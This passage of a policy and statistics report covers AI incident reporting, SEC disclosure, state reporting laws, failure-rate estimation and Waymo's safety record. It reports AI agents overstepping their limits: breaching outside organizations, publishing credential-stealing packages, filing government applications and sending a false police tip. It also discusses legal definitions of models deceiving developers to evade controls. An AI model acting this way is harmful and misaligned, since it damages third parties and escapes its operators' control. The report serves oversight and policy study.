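| Anthropic models breached three organizations | From April | Anthropic | July 30, from Anthropic |
| An Anthropic model filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live US government site | May and August | Anthropic | October, from Anthropic |
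| An Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police | July | Anthropic, in late September | October, from Anthropic |

Two more OpenAI cases came to light after the Hugging Face breach, according to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*. In May, OpenAI agents had flooded the public software library RubyGems with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. The Medicare case, in June, was a breach of an Australian government health portal.

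Most of these incidents arose in testing or training, not in customers' use, so ordinary users' reviews, votes and complaints would not have revealed them. The incidents are also uncertain evidence about the products customers buy. For example, in the test that led to the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity, and one of the two models was unreleased. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, list what an outsider would need to know to interpret the event, including how hard the test environment was to escape, what instructions the agents had, and whether OpenAI had seen similar behavior before.

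Ranking developers by the number of rows in such a table would be a mistake. Anthropic appears three times partly because it searched its records and published what it found. A company that didn't search would appear only if a victim traced the damage to it. The Philadelphia police criticized Anthropic for taking about two months to detect and report the false tip. That delay is evidence about the company's monitoring, but an observer can measure it only because Anthropic disclosed the case.

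### Pauses, restricted access and shelved releases

Developers also reveal something when they pause a model's training, limit it to selected customers or cancel its release. Observers have reason to take these decisions seriously because the developer gives something up by making them, but the model may be unusually dangerous or the developer may be unusually careful.

Suppose an observer thinks that a developer is equally likely to be careful or careless, and that its new model is equally likely to be dangerous or ordinary. Each of the four combinations then has a 25 percent chance. The table gives an invented probability that the developer pauses in each case.

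| | Dangerous model | Ordinary model |
|---|---|---|
| Careful developer | 80% | 30% |
| Careless developer | 10% | 0% |

If the developer pauses, the probability that the model is dangerous rises from 50 to 75 percent, and the probability that the developer is careful rises from 50 to 92 percent. The probability of the worst combination, a careless developer with a dangerous model, falls from 25 to 8 percent. If the developer doesn't pause, the probability that the model is dangerous falls to 39 percent, but the probability of the worst combination rises to 32 percent. An observer who simply treated pauses as bad news would favor the developers most likely to release something dangerous.

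Developers may also pause for other reasons, such as a shortage of computing power, a disappointing product or a wish for publicity. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of its text generator GPT-2 because of concerns about misuse, and some researchers accused it of seeking attention. It released the model that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far. The lack of strong evidence didn't settle whether withholding the model had been prudent, because a precaution can be reasonable even if it turns out to have been unnecessary.

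A pause is easier to interpret if the developer announced beforehand which test result would cause one. Observers then know roughly what the developer found, if it follows its own rule. Restricted access also means the model is used less, so a few months without incidents are much weaker evidence of safety for a model available to only a hundred companies than for one with a hundred million users.

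### What companies publish after release

Developers publish much more about a model's abilities than about what happens once people use it. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, a project led by researchers at Stanford, scores AI companies on what they disclose. Its average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Use and impact after release were among the subjects companies disclosed least about, along with training data and computing power. Some of the fall may come from changes to the index, which added questions in 2025, including some about monitoring and usage.

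Companies with shares listed in the United States must tell the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) about material risks, meaning those a reasonable investor would consider important. They can face legal liability for misleading statements, which should make their filings more reliable than a blog post. Two studies from 2026 examined whether AI incidents appear in these filings.

Chincholikar and Chawla (2026), in *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, took 1,389 incidents from the AI Incident Database and were able to link 307 of them to 21 listed companies. For each linked incident, they searched the company's annual, quarterly and current reports from the following 12 months. The company identified the incident in only four cases (1.3 percent). In three more, it mentioned only a legal consequence, such as a lawsuit. In 278, it gave a general warning about the same kind of technology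 or harm, and in 22 it reported nothing related.

The incidents that did appear had mostly cost money or led to legal proceedings. The reported effects were about $304 million at the property company Zillow and $478 million at Cruise, General Motors' self-driving taxi business. To check whether their search had missed any disclosures, the researchers read all the relevant filings for 40 of the other incidents and found none. With a sample of that size, the search could still have missed disclosures for up to about 7 percent, or around 20 of the 300 incidents. Even then, companies would have disclosed fewer than one in ten.

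Chincholikar and Chawla stress that the missing incidents do not show that anyone broke the law. They rated the harm as limited in 215 of the 307 cases, and Alphabet and Meta together account for more than half of the sample. At companies that large, even a serious injury may make no difference to an investor.

In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) compared incidents from three databases with the risks companies disclosed in SEC filings, to see whether the companies had warned of the right type of harm. They sorted both into the same 24 types, mostly using language models. For 1,901 incidents, they had filings from both before and after the event. In 950 of these (50.0 percent), the company disclosed that type of risk neither before the incident nor in its next filing. Companies reported only 33 of the incidents (1.7 percent) themselves.

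Coverage depended heavily on who was harmed. Filings covered the risk type for 67 percent of system failures, such as false information and security weaknesses, but for only 2 percent of harms to society, such as disinformation. In November 2024, for example, Alphabet's Gemini chatbot told a student to die, a kind of harm the company had warned of. The same month, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60 to 80 percent, a kind of harm Alphabet had not warned of.

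The share of incidents without a matching warning fell from 68 percent in 2022 to 26 percent in the first half of 2026. Companies had also begun to list many more risks, so the fall may not mean that they had become better at foreseeing harm. The share of S&P 500 companies naming AI as a material risk rose from 12 percent in 2023 to 72 percent in 2025. When nearly every company gives the same warning, it barely helps predict which of them will have an incident.

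To test for this, Allmendinger and colleagues shuffled the risk types among each company's incidents from the same year. The overall share of incidents with an earlier warning stayed at 45 percent, which suggests that this share depends mainly on how many risks a company lists. But 29 percent of harms to society had an earlier warning in the shuffled data, compared with 1 percent in the real data, so the lack of warnings about those harms is not due to chance.

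Companies also seldom make specific changes to their risk disclosures after an incident. In 845 cases, the company had disclosed the type of risk both before and after the incident. It left the passage unchanged in 378 of them and made only unspecific changes in another 368, so an investor who read the next filing would usually not learn that the incident had happened.

Both studies use the AI Incident Database, so their similar figures of 1.3 and 1.7 percent are not independent confirmation. Both also leave out private companies such as OpenAI, which is linked to more incidents than any listed company except Alphabet. Anthropic filed for a stock market listing in October 2026, which would bring it under the same rules.

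### Reporting duties in the EU, California and New York

Securities law protects investors, but newer laws require AI developers to report certain incidents to public authorities even if investors wouldn't care about them. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes California's SB 53 as a way to produce evidence. Regulating too early may entrench bad rules, and waiting may leave people exposed to serious risks, so the state makes companies disclose more while it decides what else to do.

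| | European Union | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | AI Act | SB 53, in force since January 2026 | RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 |
| Who reports | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations | Same as California |
| Trigger | A "serious incident", such as a death or serious harm to health, property or the environment | A "critical safety incident" | Same as California |
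| Deadline | Without undue delay | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is such a risk |
| Who sees the report | The EU's AI Office, which may share information with other countries | The Office of Emergency Services and the attorney general, who may share it with other parts of government | A new state office |
| What the public gets | No right to the report | A yearly summary | No access to reports; from 2028 the office sends a yearly anonymized summary to the governor and legislative leaders |

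National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) gives the California deadlines, and Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) covers the New York rules. On November 10, 2026, New York opened its portal for developers to register. Large developers there face penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois passed a similar law in July 2026, also with a 72-hour deadline. It will require large developers to hire independent auditors from 2028, according to National Law Review's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

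New York's 72-hour deadline starts running only when a developer determines that an incident happened or learns enough to have good reason to believe it did. Anthropic took about two months to discover the false police tip. Even if the law had been in force and had covered that event, those two months would not have counted toward the 72 hours.

The three states define a critical safety incident identically. Three of the four categories require harm to have already happened. For example, if someone steals a model or its developer loses control of it, the developer has to report this only if it leads to death or bodily injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test meant to provoke such behavior and shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe. Catastrophe here means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1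 billion in damage.

### What the Hugging Face breach revealed about the laws

In July, Arnold and Llerena concluded that OpenAI might have had no duty to report the breach in any of the three states. Nobody had been injured. The agents might have deceived OpenAI, but public information didn't show whether they tried to conceal anything. It was even harder to establish whether the breach demonstrated a greater risk of catastrophe. The two lawyers point out that a developer would need to investigate to answer such questions, even though the purpose of a report is to start an investigation.

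The public learned of the incident because Hugging Face and OpenAI chose to disclose it. California officials later said that it did not meet the state's threshold, according to GovAI's September 2026 policy brief, *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. OpenAI did notify the EU authorities, but GovAI points out that the EU does not require an independent investigation or require developers to share what they learned with the rest of the industry. GovAI argues that the case shows an important safety failure can occur without triggering a report or any wider learning.

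The notification in Europe is also weaker evidence for the EU's rules than it seems, because OpenAI's legal duty was uncertain there too. The EU wrote the AI Act's definition of a serious incident for AI systems with a specific purpose, before it added rules for general-purpose models. Only one harm in that definition, "serious harm to property", could plausibly fit the breach, and lawyers tend to read that as damage to physical objects. The European Commission's guidelines add serious cybersecurity breaches, but the guidelines do not bind companies or courts.

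The Act also applies mainly to models on the EU market, but the model most responsible for the breach was internal. LawAI argues that a report was due anyway because GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released on July 9, was also involved. OpenAI did not report the RubyGems incident to the AI Office, and it hasn't said whether it reported the Australian one. A regulator that receives one report out of three similar events could easily misjudge how often they occur.

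Even a report that California requires may contain little detail. The developer must give the date, the reason the incident qualifies, whether it involved internal use, and a short description. The developer doesn't have to answer the questions that Arnold and Llerena consider necessary for understanding the Hugging Face case, and SB 53 does not authorize the state to demand a technical investigation.

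An executive order has since directed California officials to recommend a broader definition that would cover cases like this one. LawAI proposes triggers that a developer can observe, such as a model getting around its controls or carrying out a cyberattack on its own, whether or not harm follows. This would remove the need to guess a model's intentions or the probability of a catastrophe.

### New federal steps since October 2026

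The US government moved toward such a definition in October. After Anthropic disclosed the visa applications, the White House's new Super Intelligence Force said developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. It put Emil Michael, a senior defense official, in charge of designing a disclosure process. The day after the task force's first formal meeting, three federal agencies responsible for technical standards and security published guidance on incidents during the training and testing of advanced agents.

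Hoefer explains that the guidance defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions without instructions and thereby compromises the limits its operator set. An incident counts even if it affects nobody outside the company. Cases in which an attacker manipulated the agent do not count, because they are better evidence of the attacker's skill than of what the agent does when left alone. The visa applications and the Hugging Face breach both seem to fit the definition, although neither caused a physical injury.

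The guidance also covers near misses and asks developers to preserve logs, reconstruct what the agents did and find the cause before restarting a system. Outsiders lacked these details in July. But the guidance is voluntary, and it creates channels to federal agencies, not to the public. A bill in Congress would require reports to the Department of Commerce within seven days, according to the Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*.

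### Lessons from nine safety-critical industries

In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2026) compared reporting systems in nine other fields: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They found that few systems try both to learn from incidents and to hold someone responsible. People are less likely to report voluntarily to an agency that might fine them, so a government that wants to do both may need two systems.

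American aviation separates voluntary reporting and accident investigation from regulation. The Federal Aviation Administration regulates the industry, but NASA, which has no power over airlines, runs the voluntary reporting system. NASA can guarantee anonymity and offer some protection from liability. The National Transportation Safety Board, which also has no regulatory power, investigates accidents. The state AI laws instead require reports and impose fines for failing to report. This may secure reports of obvious disasters, but it gives engineers little reason to volunteer an embarrassing near miss.

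Reports also need to come from more than one kind of source. Farm workers, doctors, laboratories and poison control centers may each know part of what happened in a pesticide incident, and all of them have some way to report it. A longer version of Wei and Heim's paper (2025) cites a study of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft, which estimated that 91 percent of them reached the regulator's reporting systems. Most of the reports came through one central system, but at least ten others contributed. An analyst who knows roughly what share of events gets reported can estimate the total fairly well from the number of reports, but nobody can yet do this for AI incidents.

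### The case against broad duties

Lawmakers could broaden a narrow reporting law to include near misses and incidents during testing, as GovAI recommends, but the extra reports could overwhelm the officials who receive them. Suppose developers file 10,000 reports a year, of which 50 need urgent action, and officials correctly sort 95 percent of the urgent reports and 95 percent of the rest. They would flag about 545 reports as urgent, more than nine in ten of them false alarms, and would miss two or three of the urgent ones.

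Writing reports also takes time, often from engineers trying to contain the damage. A company that operates in several jurisdictions may have to report the same event under different definitions and deadlines. Detailed reports could reveal trade secrets, or weaknesses that an attacker could use before anyone fixes them.

The most serious objection is that requiring developers to report what they find can discourage them from looking. Imagine two developers whose agents each cross a boundary 1,000 times in a year. One monitors its agents closely, detects 800 cases and reports them all. The other detects and reports 100. Both have obeyed the law, but the careful developer looks eight times as dangerous and has given potential plaintiffs eight times as much material. In Dye's terms, the law has made it more attractive to have nothing to disclose. According to LawAI, California already has a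 version of this problem. Large developers must send the state summaries of whatever internal risk assessments they choose to carry out, so they can limit what the state learns by assessing less.

Some of these drawbacks depend on how the law is written. Arnold and Llerena suggest that a developer could send a simple notice during an emergency and the details afterwards, and could report less urgent events at regular intervals. Requiring reports of many kinds of incident is easier to justify if each report is short. LawAI would add a duty to maintain reasonable procedures for detecting incidents. This would address the incentive not to look for them, but an official would have to judge what is reasonable. On balance, the Hugging Face breach is a strong reason to require at least a short notice when an agent attacks an outside company. The case for requiring a report of every near miss is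 weaker until officials have the staff to read the reports.

Reporting duties on developers would not cover models that anyone can download and run. Matias and Zhang point out that developers of such models have little ability to observe incidents, and they want the duties to extend to businesses that deploy the models. They also criticize New York's computing threshold, because a smaller model can still do damage if someone gives it tools and lets it act on its own. If this happens on a private computer, the developer has no logs of it and may sincerely believe it has nothing to report.

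## From incident counts to failure rates

An observer needs to know the exposure, meaning how much a system was used, to turn an incident count into a failure rate. Outsiders have only the count for most AI systems, so they couldn't calculate a failure rate even if every developer reported every incident.

### Rising incidents and rising use

The AI Incident Database lists 55 percent more incidents for 2025 than for 2024. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report on how insurers could cover AI agents, states that daily messages to ChatGPT grew 5.8-fold over the same period. Dividing 1.55 by 5.8 gives 0.27, so incidents per message seem to have fallen by 73 percent.

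That conclusion would be premature. The relation between a count and a rate is

failure rate = recorded incidents / (reporting probability × exposure)

and here the reporting probability is unknown. If the filters between a harm and the database let through 3.7 times fewer harms in 2025 than in 2024, perhaps because journalists had tired of ordinary chatbot errors, the failure rate did not change at all. If they let through more, it fell by more than 73 percent.

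The exposure figure also doesn't match the incident count. The database covers all kinds of AI, including self-driving cars and tools for making deepfakes, but the messages went to a single product. Most of those messages, such as requests for recipes, could not have led to the harms in the database, such as wrongful arrests. To get a failure rate, an observer would divide the number of harms of one kind from one system by the number of occasions on which that system could have caused them.

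Comparisons between products have the same problem. In one count of incidents from 2025, ChatGPT appears in 35 cases, and Grok, Claude and Gemini in 11 each. If people had ten times as many conversations with ChatGPT as with Claude, ChatGPT's incident rate would be about a third of Claude's, despite its higher count. Products with equal counts can also differ in safety. The probability that a failure is reported differs between products too. Grok answers people in public on X, where anyone can take a screenshot of a bad answer, while much of Claude's work happens on programmers' own computers.

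Even with perfect exposure data, 11 cases would be too few to estimate a failure rate precisely. By the usual statistics for rare events, a product that led to 11 recorded cases in one year could have a long-run average of about 5.5 to 20 cases a year. Three products with identical counts could therefore differ more than threefold in how often they cause recorded harm.

### Comparing reports when exposure is unknown

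Drug regulators have long worked with reports of side effects without knowing exactly how many people took each drug. One of their methods, disproportionality analysis, compares the mix of reports instead of their number. The most common measure is the proportional reporting ratio:

PRR = [a/(a + b)] / [c/(c + d)]

The table applies it to invented reports about chatbots.

| | Dangerous medical advice | Other harms | All reports |
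|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot A | a = 30 | b = 70 | 100 |
| All other chatbots | c = 40 | d = 360 | 400 |

Dangerous medical advice makes up 30 percent of the reports about chatbot A and 10 percent of the reports about the other chatbots, so the PRR is 3. If chatbot A had ten times as many users, it would have about 300 reports of dangerous medical advice and 700 of other harms, and the PRR would still be 3. Underreporting also cancels out if it affects every kind of harm equally, as it did for the hospital that sorted its error reports by type of appointment.

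A common rule of thumb in drug safety is to investigate a side effect if it has at least three reports, a PRR of at least 2 and a statistical test showing that chance is an unlikely explanation. Investigators then look for better evidence, because a product can have a high PRR without being more dangerous. If Chatbot A is popular with patients and gets more medical questions than other chatbots, it could have a PRR of 3 even if its advice is no worse per question. A lawsuit over its medical advice could also double the reports of that one harm, from 30 to 60, and raise the PRR to 4.6.

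The ratio can also rise when a product becomes safer. Suppose the developer fixes most of chatbot A's other faults, so that reports of other harms fall from 70 to 20. Medical advice now makes up 60 percent of its reports, and the PRR doubles to 6, although the advice is no worse. Conversely, a chatbot that is five times as dangerous as its rivals in every respect has a PRR of 1 for every harm. Disproportionality can therefore help an observer find what is unusual about a product, but it cannot rank products by safety. With only 11 cases for a product, it can hardly even show what is unusual, because a single case changes a share by nine percentage points.

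### What a record without failures can prove

An observer who has counted the uses as well as the failures can do better, even if there were no failures. Suppose each use of a system fails with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance of no failure in *n* uses is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound on *p* is the value at which such a clean record would have had only a 5 percent chance:

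(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is nearly −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

A hospital that checks 300 of a chatbot's answers and finds none dangerous can conclude, with 95 percent confidence, that at most 1 percent are dangerous. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If the hospital's staff ask 1,000 questions a day, a 1 percent rate would still mean ten dangerous answers daily.

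The bound assumes that the hospital would recognize every failure. If its checkers notice only one dangerous answer in five, a clean record bounds only the rate of failures they can notice, and the bound on all failures rises to 3/(0.2 × 300), or 5 percent. The bound also assumes that the tests are independent, and asking the same question 300 times is closer to one test than to 300.

A widely cited study from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, applied this reasoning to self-driving cars. In 2013, the death rate on American roads was 1.09 per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95 percent confidence that a self-driving car is at least as safe, a company would have to drive 3/(1.09 × 10⁻⁸), or about 275 million miles, without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need more than 12 years to cover that distance. The study concluded that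 test driving alone could not show whether these cars were safe enough before they went on sale.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

RAND's 95 percent confidence means that a car more dangerous than a human driver would have at most a 5 percent chance of passing the test. The probability that a car that passes is safe also depends on how likely it was to be safe before the test. Bayesian updating takes this into account, but it normally requires the assessor to assign a probability to every possible death rate. Hardly anyone can justify all of those probabilities, and when there are few or no failures to learn from, the unjustified ones can determine the result.

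In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only a few beliefs that the evidence supports, and the method finds the least favorable conclusion consistent with them. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a company that aims to build a car 100 times safer than a human driver. Before road testing, an assessor is 90 percent confident that the company has succeeded.

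This leaves open how bad the car might be if the company has failed. A terrible car would probably have killed someone early in the test, so the hardest possibility to rule out is a car only just more dangerous than a human driver. The method puts the whole remaining 10 percent there. It also assumes that a successful car only just meets its target. After *n* miles without a death, the probability that the car is at least as safe as a human driver is then no lower than

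θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − *p*)ⁿ]

where θ is the prior confidence of 90 percent, ε is the target death rate per mile and *p* is the human one.

With these numbers, 69 million miles without a death are enough for 95 percent confidence, a quarter of RAND's distance. A car that meets the target would drive that far without a death 99 percent of the time, and a car barely worse than a human driver would do so 47 percent of the time. The likelihood ratio is about 2.1, which raises the odds that the car meets the target from 9:1 to 19:1. But if the assessor starts with only 10 percent confidence that the car meets the target, it needs 476 million miles.

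An assessor who started with 95 percent confidence would need no road testing, so the source of that confidence matters a great deal. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing it on simple backup systems, such as one that brings the car to a safe stop, because engineers can verify these with conventional methods. The record of similar systems can also help. It is hard to see what could serve as such a backup for a chatbot, which usually has no equivalent of a safe stop. An outside observer would also have to get most of this evidence from the developer.

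The conservative method can require more testing than RAND's approach. In another of Zhao's examples, a fleet has had 43 deaths, and the assessor wants 95 percent confidence that the fleet's death rate is 20 percent below that of human drivers. RAND's approach requires about 5 billion miles, while the conservative method requires 79 billion, even with 90 percent prior confidence.

Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, stress that the most conservative assumption depends on the claim being assessed. An assumption that is cautious about whether a death rate is below some limit may be too optimistic about the chance of driving the next million miles safely. The standard version of the method also treats each mile as independent, and small departures from independence can change the result considerably.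 For example, a car tested during a long dry spell may have a clean record mainly because of the weather. Companies can still use such bounds to decide how fast to expand a fleet, as long as they check these assumptions.

### Waymo's record

Waymo, the self-driving taxi company, now drives more than 4 million miles a week, so it covers RAND's 275 million miles in about 16 months. Its safety record is probably the best-measured of any AI system in public use.

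Waymo (2026) compared the crash rates of its cars over more than 220 million driverless miles, through the end of March 2026, with those of human drivers in the same areas. Its cars had 94 percent fewer crashes that caused serious or fatal injuries, and 82 percent fewer that caused any reported injury. By the end of June, after 271.3 million miles, the reductions were 95 and 82 percent.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund, did its own analysis of about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 68 percent fewer crashes than human drivers had.

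The gap between 94 and 68 percent comes largely from counting different things. Waymo's headline figure covers only crashes with serious injuries or deaths, while IIHS counted every crash that a person would typically report to the police. For crashes with any injury, IIHS found a reduction of 81 percent, close to Waymo's 82. The reduction also varies by type of crash. Waymo's cars had 96 percent fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, but only 48 percent fewer rear-end injury crashes, where a car can do little about the driver behind it.

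The results for individual cities agree much less well.

| | IIHS: police-reportable crashes, 2021–2024 | Waymo: crashes with any injury, to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All locations | 68% fewer | 82% fewer |
| Phoenix | 76% fewer | 71% fewer |
| San Francisco | 35% fewer | 90% fewer |
| Los Angeles | 71% fewer | 65% fewer |
| Austin | 4% more | 84% fewer |

Austin is the easiest to explain, because Waymo had driven little there by 2024 and the IIHS sample was small. In San Francisco, the choice of human benchmark probably matters a lot. Waymo's injury rates in San Francisco and Phoenix are similar, at 0.67 and 0.56 crashes per million miles, but its benchmark for human drivers is 6.71 in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. Waymo weights the human rates toward the parts of each city where its cars drive most, and dense areas have more crashes. This adjustment is sensible, but it makes a city's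 percentage depend as much on the estimate for humans as on the cars.

Waymo also corrects for injury crashes that human drivers never report to the police, an estimated 32 percent of the total. Without this correction, its overall reduction in injury crashes would be about 74 percent instead of 82 percent. The reduction is large either way, but its exact size is uncertain because it depends on this estimate.

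The figure for serious injuries is also weak, because Waymo had so few of these crashes. Waymo estimates that human drivers would have had 55 more over the same distance, which implies about 58 for humans and 3 for Waymo. With numbers this small, chance alone leaves a range of roughly 85 to 99 percent for the reduction. Deaths are even rarer. At the national rate that RAND used, human drivers would have had about three deaths in 271 million miles, too few for a separate comparison to show much.

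### What makes the measurement possible

IIHS could calculate a rate because it had crash counts, mileage and a human comparison. Since 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration has required companies to report crashes involving self-driving vehicles, but not mileage, which Waymo publishes voluntarily. IIHS identified 50 police-reportable crashes involving Cruise vehicles and 10 involving those of Zoox, another self-driving taxi company, but could not calculate a rate for either company.

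Companies also had to report scrapes that no human driver would mention to the police, such as a car's underside touching the ground as it turned into a parking lot. The researchers removed hundreds of duplicates from the raw reports, along with events in which the automation was off or no real crash had happened. They judged only 22 percent of the remaining 736 crashes serious enough for a human driver to report.

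Comparing crash rates can mislead if one rate is based on crashes and the other on vehicles. In 2022, the United States had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles, because most crashes involve more than one vehicle. A taxi company counts each of its own cars that crashes, so comparing its rate with the 1.9 instead of the 3.3 would make the company look almost twice as dangerous as it should.

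The two analyses use independent methods, but both rely on Waymo's crash reports and mileage. The regulator can investigate incomplete reports, which gives Waymo a reason to be accurate. Both analyses also compare Waymo with the average for human drivers, including those who are drunk or half asleep. Waymo says that this comparison does not establish whether its cars are safe enough, which it decides through a separate review before releasing new software.

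Outsiders can't calculate a similar figure for a chatbot's medical advice because they don't know how many medical conversations it has, how many lead to harm, or how much harm people suffer when they ask a search engine or a relative instead.

### What survives a software update

Waymo's mileage combines the records of successive versions of its software, but a passenger rides in only the latest. Zhao and colleagues calculated how much an old version's record can count toward a new one's. Suppose an earlier version has driven the 69 million miles without a death that gave the assessor 95 percent confidence. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no more dangerous, the new version needs no further miles. If the assessor is only 99 percent confident of that, it needs 19 million, and at 80 percent it needs about 170 million.

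The new version could need more miles than the old one did because the assessor was 90 percent confident that the old version was 100 times safer than a human driver, but has no such belief about the new one. The assessor is only 80 percent confident that the new version is no worse than the old one. In the least favorable case, the other 20 percent is the probability that it is slightly more dangerous than a human driver. Confidence in the company's process for testing updates can therefore greatly reduce the miles needed.

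If a new version of Waymo's software drives for four weeks without a serious-injury crash, it has covered about 16 million miles. The rule of three then gives an upper bound of 0.19 such crashes per million miles, just below the human benchmark of 0.21. This would barely show that the new version was as safe as human drivers, much less that it had kept its predecessor's 95 percent advantage over them. Waymo's results have stayed similar as it expanded, but this is better evidence about how the company develops and checks its software than about any single version.

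Zhao, Robu and colleagues note in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) that a fatal crash during testing may also force the company to redesign the car, which could make the earlier data obsolete.

Serious crashes are so rare that observers may track more frequent events instead. For road tests with a human safety driver, California publishes the number of disengagements, which are occasions when the driver or the car ends automated driving. Disengagements have become rarer as the technology has improved. Zhao and colleagues argue that this trend is useful for planning tests but not for judging safety. The count depends partly on the driver, who may take over needlessly out of nervousness or miss a real danger by trusting the car too much. Drivers may also pay less attention as the software improves, so disengagements can fall partly because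 supervision has become worse. Publishing the number gives companies a reason to reduce disengagements instead of crashes. A long downward trend also does not guarantee that the latest update was an improvement.

Language models change even more often than cars do, sometimes without a new name. In August 2025, for example, faults in the systems that ran Claude degraded its answers. An outsider who collects a thousand good answers over three months may have tested several systems without knowing it.

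### When the log omits the kind of failure

An assessor may also know how many failures occurred but not what kind they were. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) studies a monitor inside a self-driving car that allows a planned maneuver or intervenes. The monitor can fail by raising a false alarm or by missing a danger, and a coarse log may record both as "failure".

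Missing detail about the kind of mistake makes no difference while there are no failures, but it can matter enormously after just one. In one scenario, a monitor makes about 900 billion correct decisions and then one mistake. To regain 95 percent confidence, an assessor who treats all mistakes alike needs roughly 10 billion further correct decisions, while one who distinguishes the two kinds of mistake needs about 10 trillion.

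Suppose the assessor can't rule out that a monitor good enough to pass would never raise a false alarm. In the least favorable case, a single false alarm would then prove that this monitor is not good enough, and no number of later successes could change that. With the coarse log, the same event looks like ordinary bad luck, so even the most cautious calculation the log permits is too optimistic.

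Salako and Muhammad recommend that an assessor who doesn't know the types repeat the calculation for every possible combination and use the worst result. Their scenarios are hypothetical, and the results apply only between significant software updates or changes in driving conditions. Public records of AI incidents are much less detailed than a car's log. An entry listing three "unsafe answers" could mean three wrong doses, or two wrong doses and one answer that helped somebody plan an attack.

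### An incident index for insurers

Trout and colleagues had no equivalent of mileage figures for language models, so they tried to use public data to determine whether incidents or usage had grown faster since 2023. The lead author works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has an interest in showing that AI agents are insurable, but the other contributors include researchers from universities and AI companies.

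Their incident index averages four series:

- incidents involving generative AI in the AI Incident Database
- OpenAI's figures on content it moderated or reported to authorities
- Anthropic's figures on banned accounts and reported content
- lawsuits over generative AI

The usage index combines the number of ChatGPT and Gemini users, daily ChatGPT messages, the total amount of text and other data that models process, and companies' spending on access to models, which counts double. Each series starts at 1 in 2023, or in the first year with data.

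By 2025, the incident index had risen to 3.8 and the usage index to 19.3. Incidents had roughly doubled each year while usage had grown about 350 percent a year, so the ratio of incidents to usage had fallen by 80 percent. To test the result, the researchers removed one or two series at a time. The ratio still fell in 44 of the 45 combinations. In the exception, the incident index included only the companies' own disclosures, and the researchers attribute the different result partly to missing data for 2023.

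Trout and colleagues acknowledge several weaknesses. They have only three yearly data points. The incident index mixes harms that happened, harms that companies prevented and harms alleged in court. Company figures rise when a company gets better at detecting abuse, and lawsuits depend on which cases lawyers think they can win. The usage figures mostly describe consumers, although the report is mainly about businesses and agents. Newer models also process far more text to answer the same question, which inflates usage.

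The most serious problem the researchers acknowledge is underreporting in the AI Incident Database. Growing attention to AI should increase the number of reports, but people may report fewer failures as the novelty wears off. The researchers suspect that underreporting has grown enough to outweigh the added attention. If so, part of the 80 percent fall reflects worse reporting rather than better AI. Removing one series at a time cannot reveal a bias that several series share.

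In the one comparison where incidents and usage come from the same company, the decline in incidents relative to usage almost disappears. OpenAI's moderation figures grew 5.1-fold from 2024 to 2025, while messages to ChatGPT grew 5.8-fold, so the ratio fell by only about 12 percent. Moderation figures are a poor measure of harm, however.

The researchers say their conclusion is directional and does not show the absolute level of risk. It also leaves out severity. An insurer's expected loss per use is the number of incidents per use multiplied by their average cost. If incidents per use fell by 80 percent while the average cost rose tenfold, the expected loss would double. Trout and colleagues think the worst incidents are becoming more serious, from chatbots that invented refund policies in 2022 to lawsuits over deaths in 2025.

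### Forecasting failures before they happen

All of these methods need either observed failures or a long record without any. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to use a small test to predict how a model will fail across a much larger number of requests. Most of the researchers work at Anthropic.

A language model chooses its words partly at random, so a request it refuses a thousand times may succeed on the next attempt. Jones and colleagues call the chance that a request produces the harmful behavior that request's elicitation probability. This provides more information than a pass or fail. If 900 requests all fail to produce anything harmful, the rule of three gives only an upper bound of one in 300 on the failure rate. The elicitation probabilities also show how close the most effective requests came to producing harm.

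The forecast uses extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the worst flood in a century from a few decades of records. The researchers convert each elicitation probability *p* into a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln *p*)

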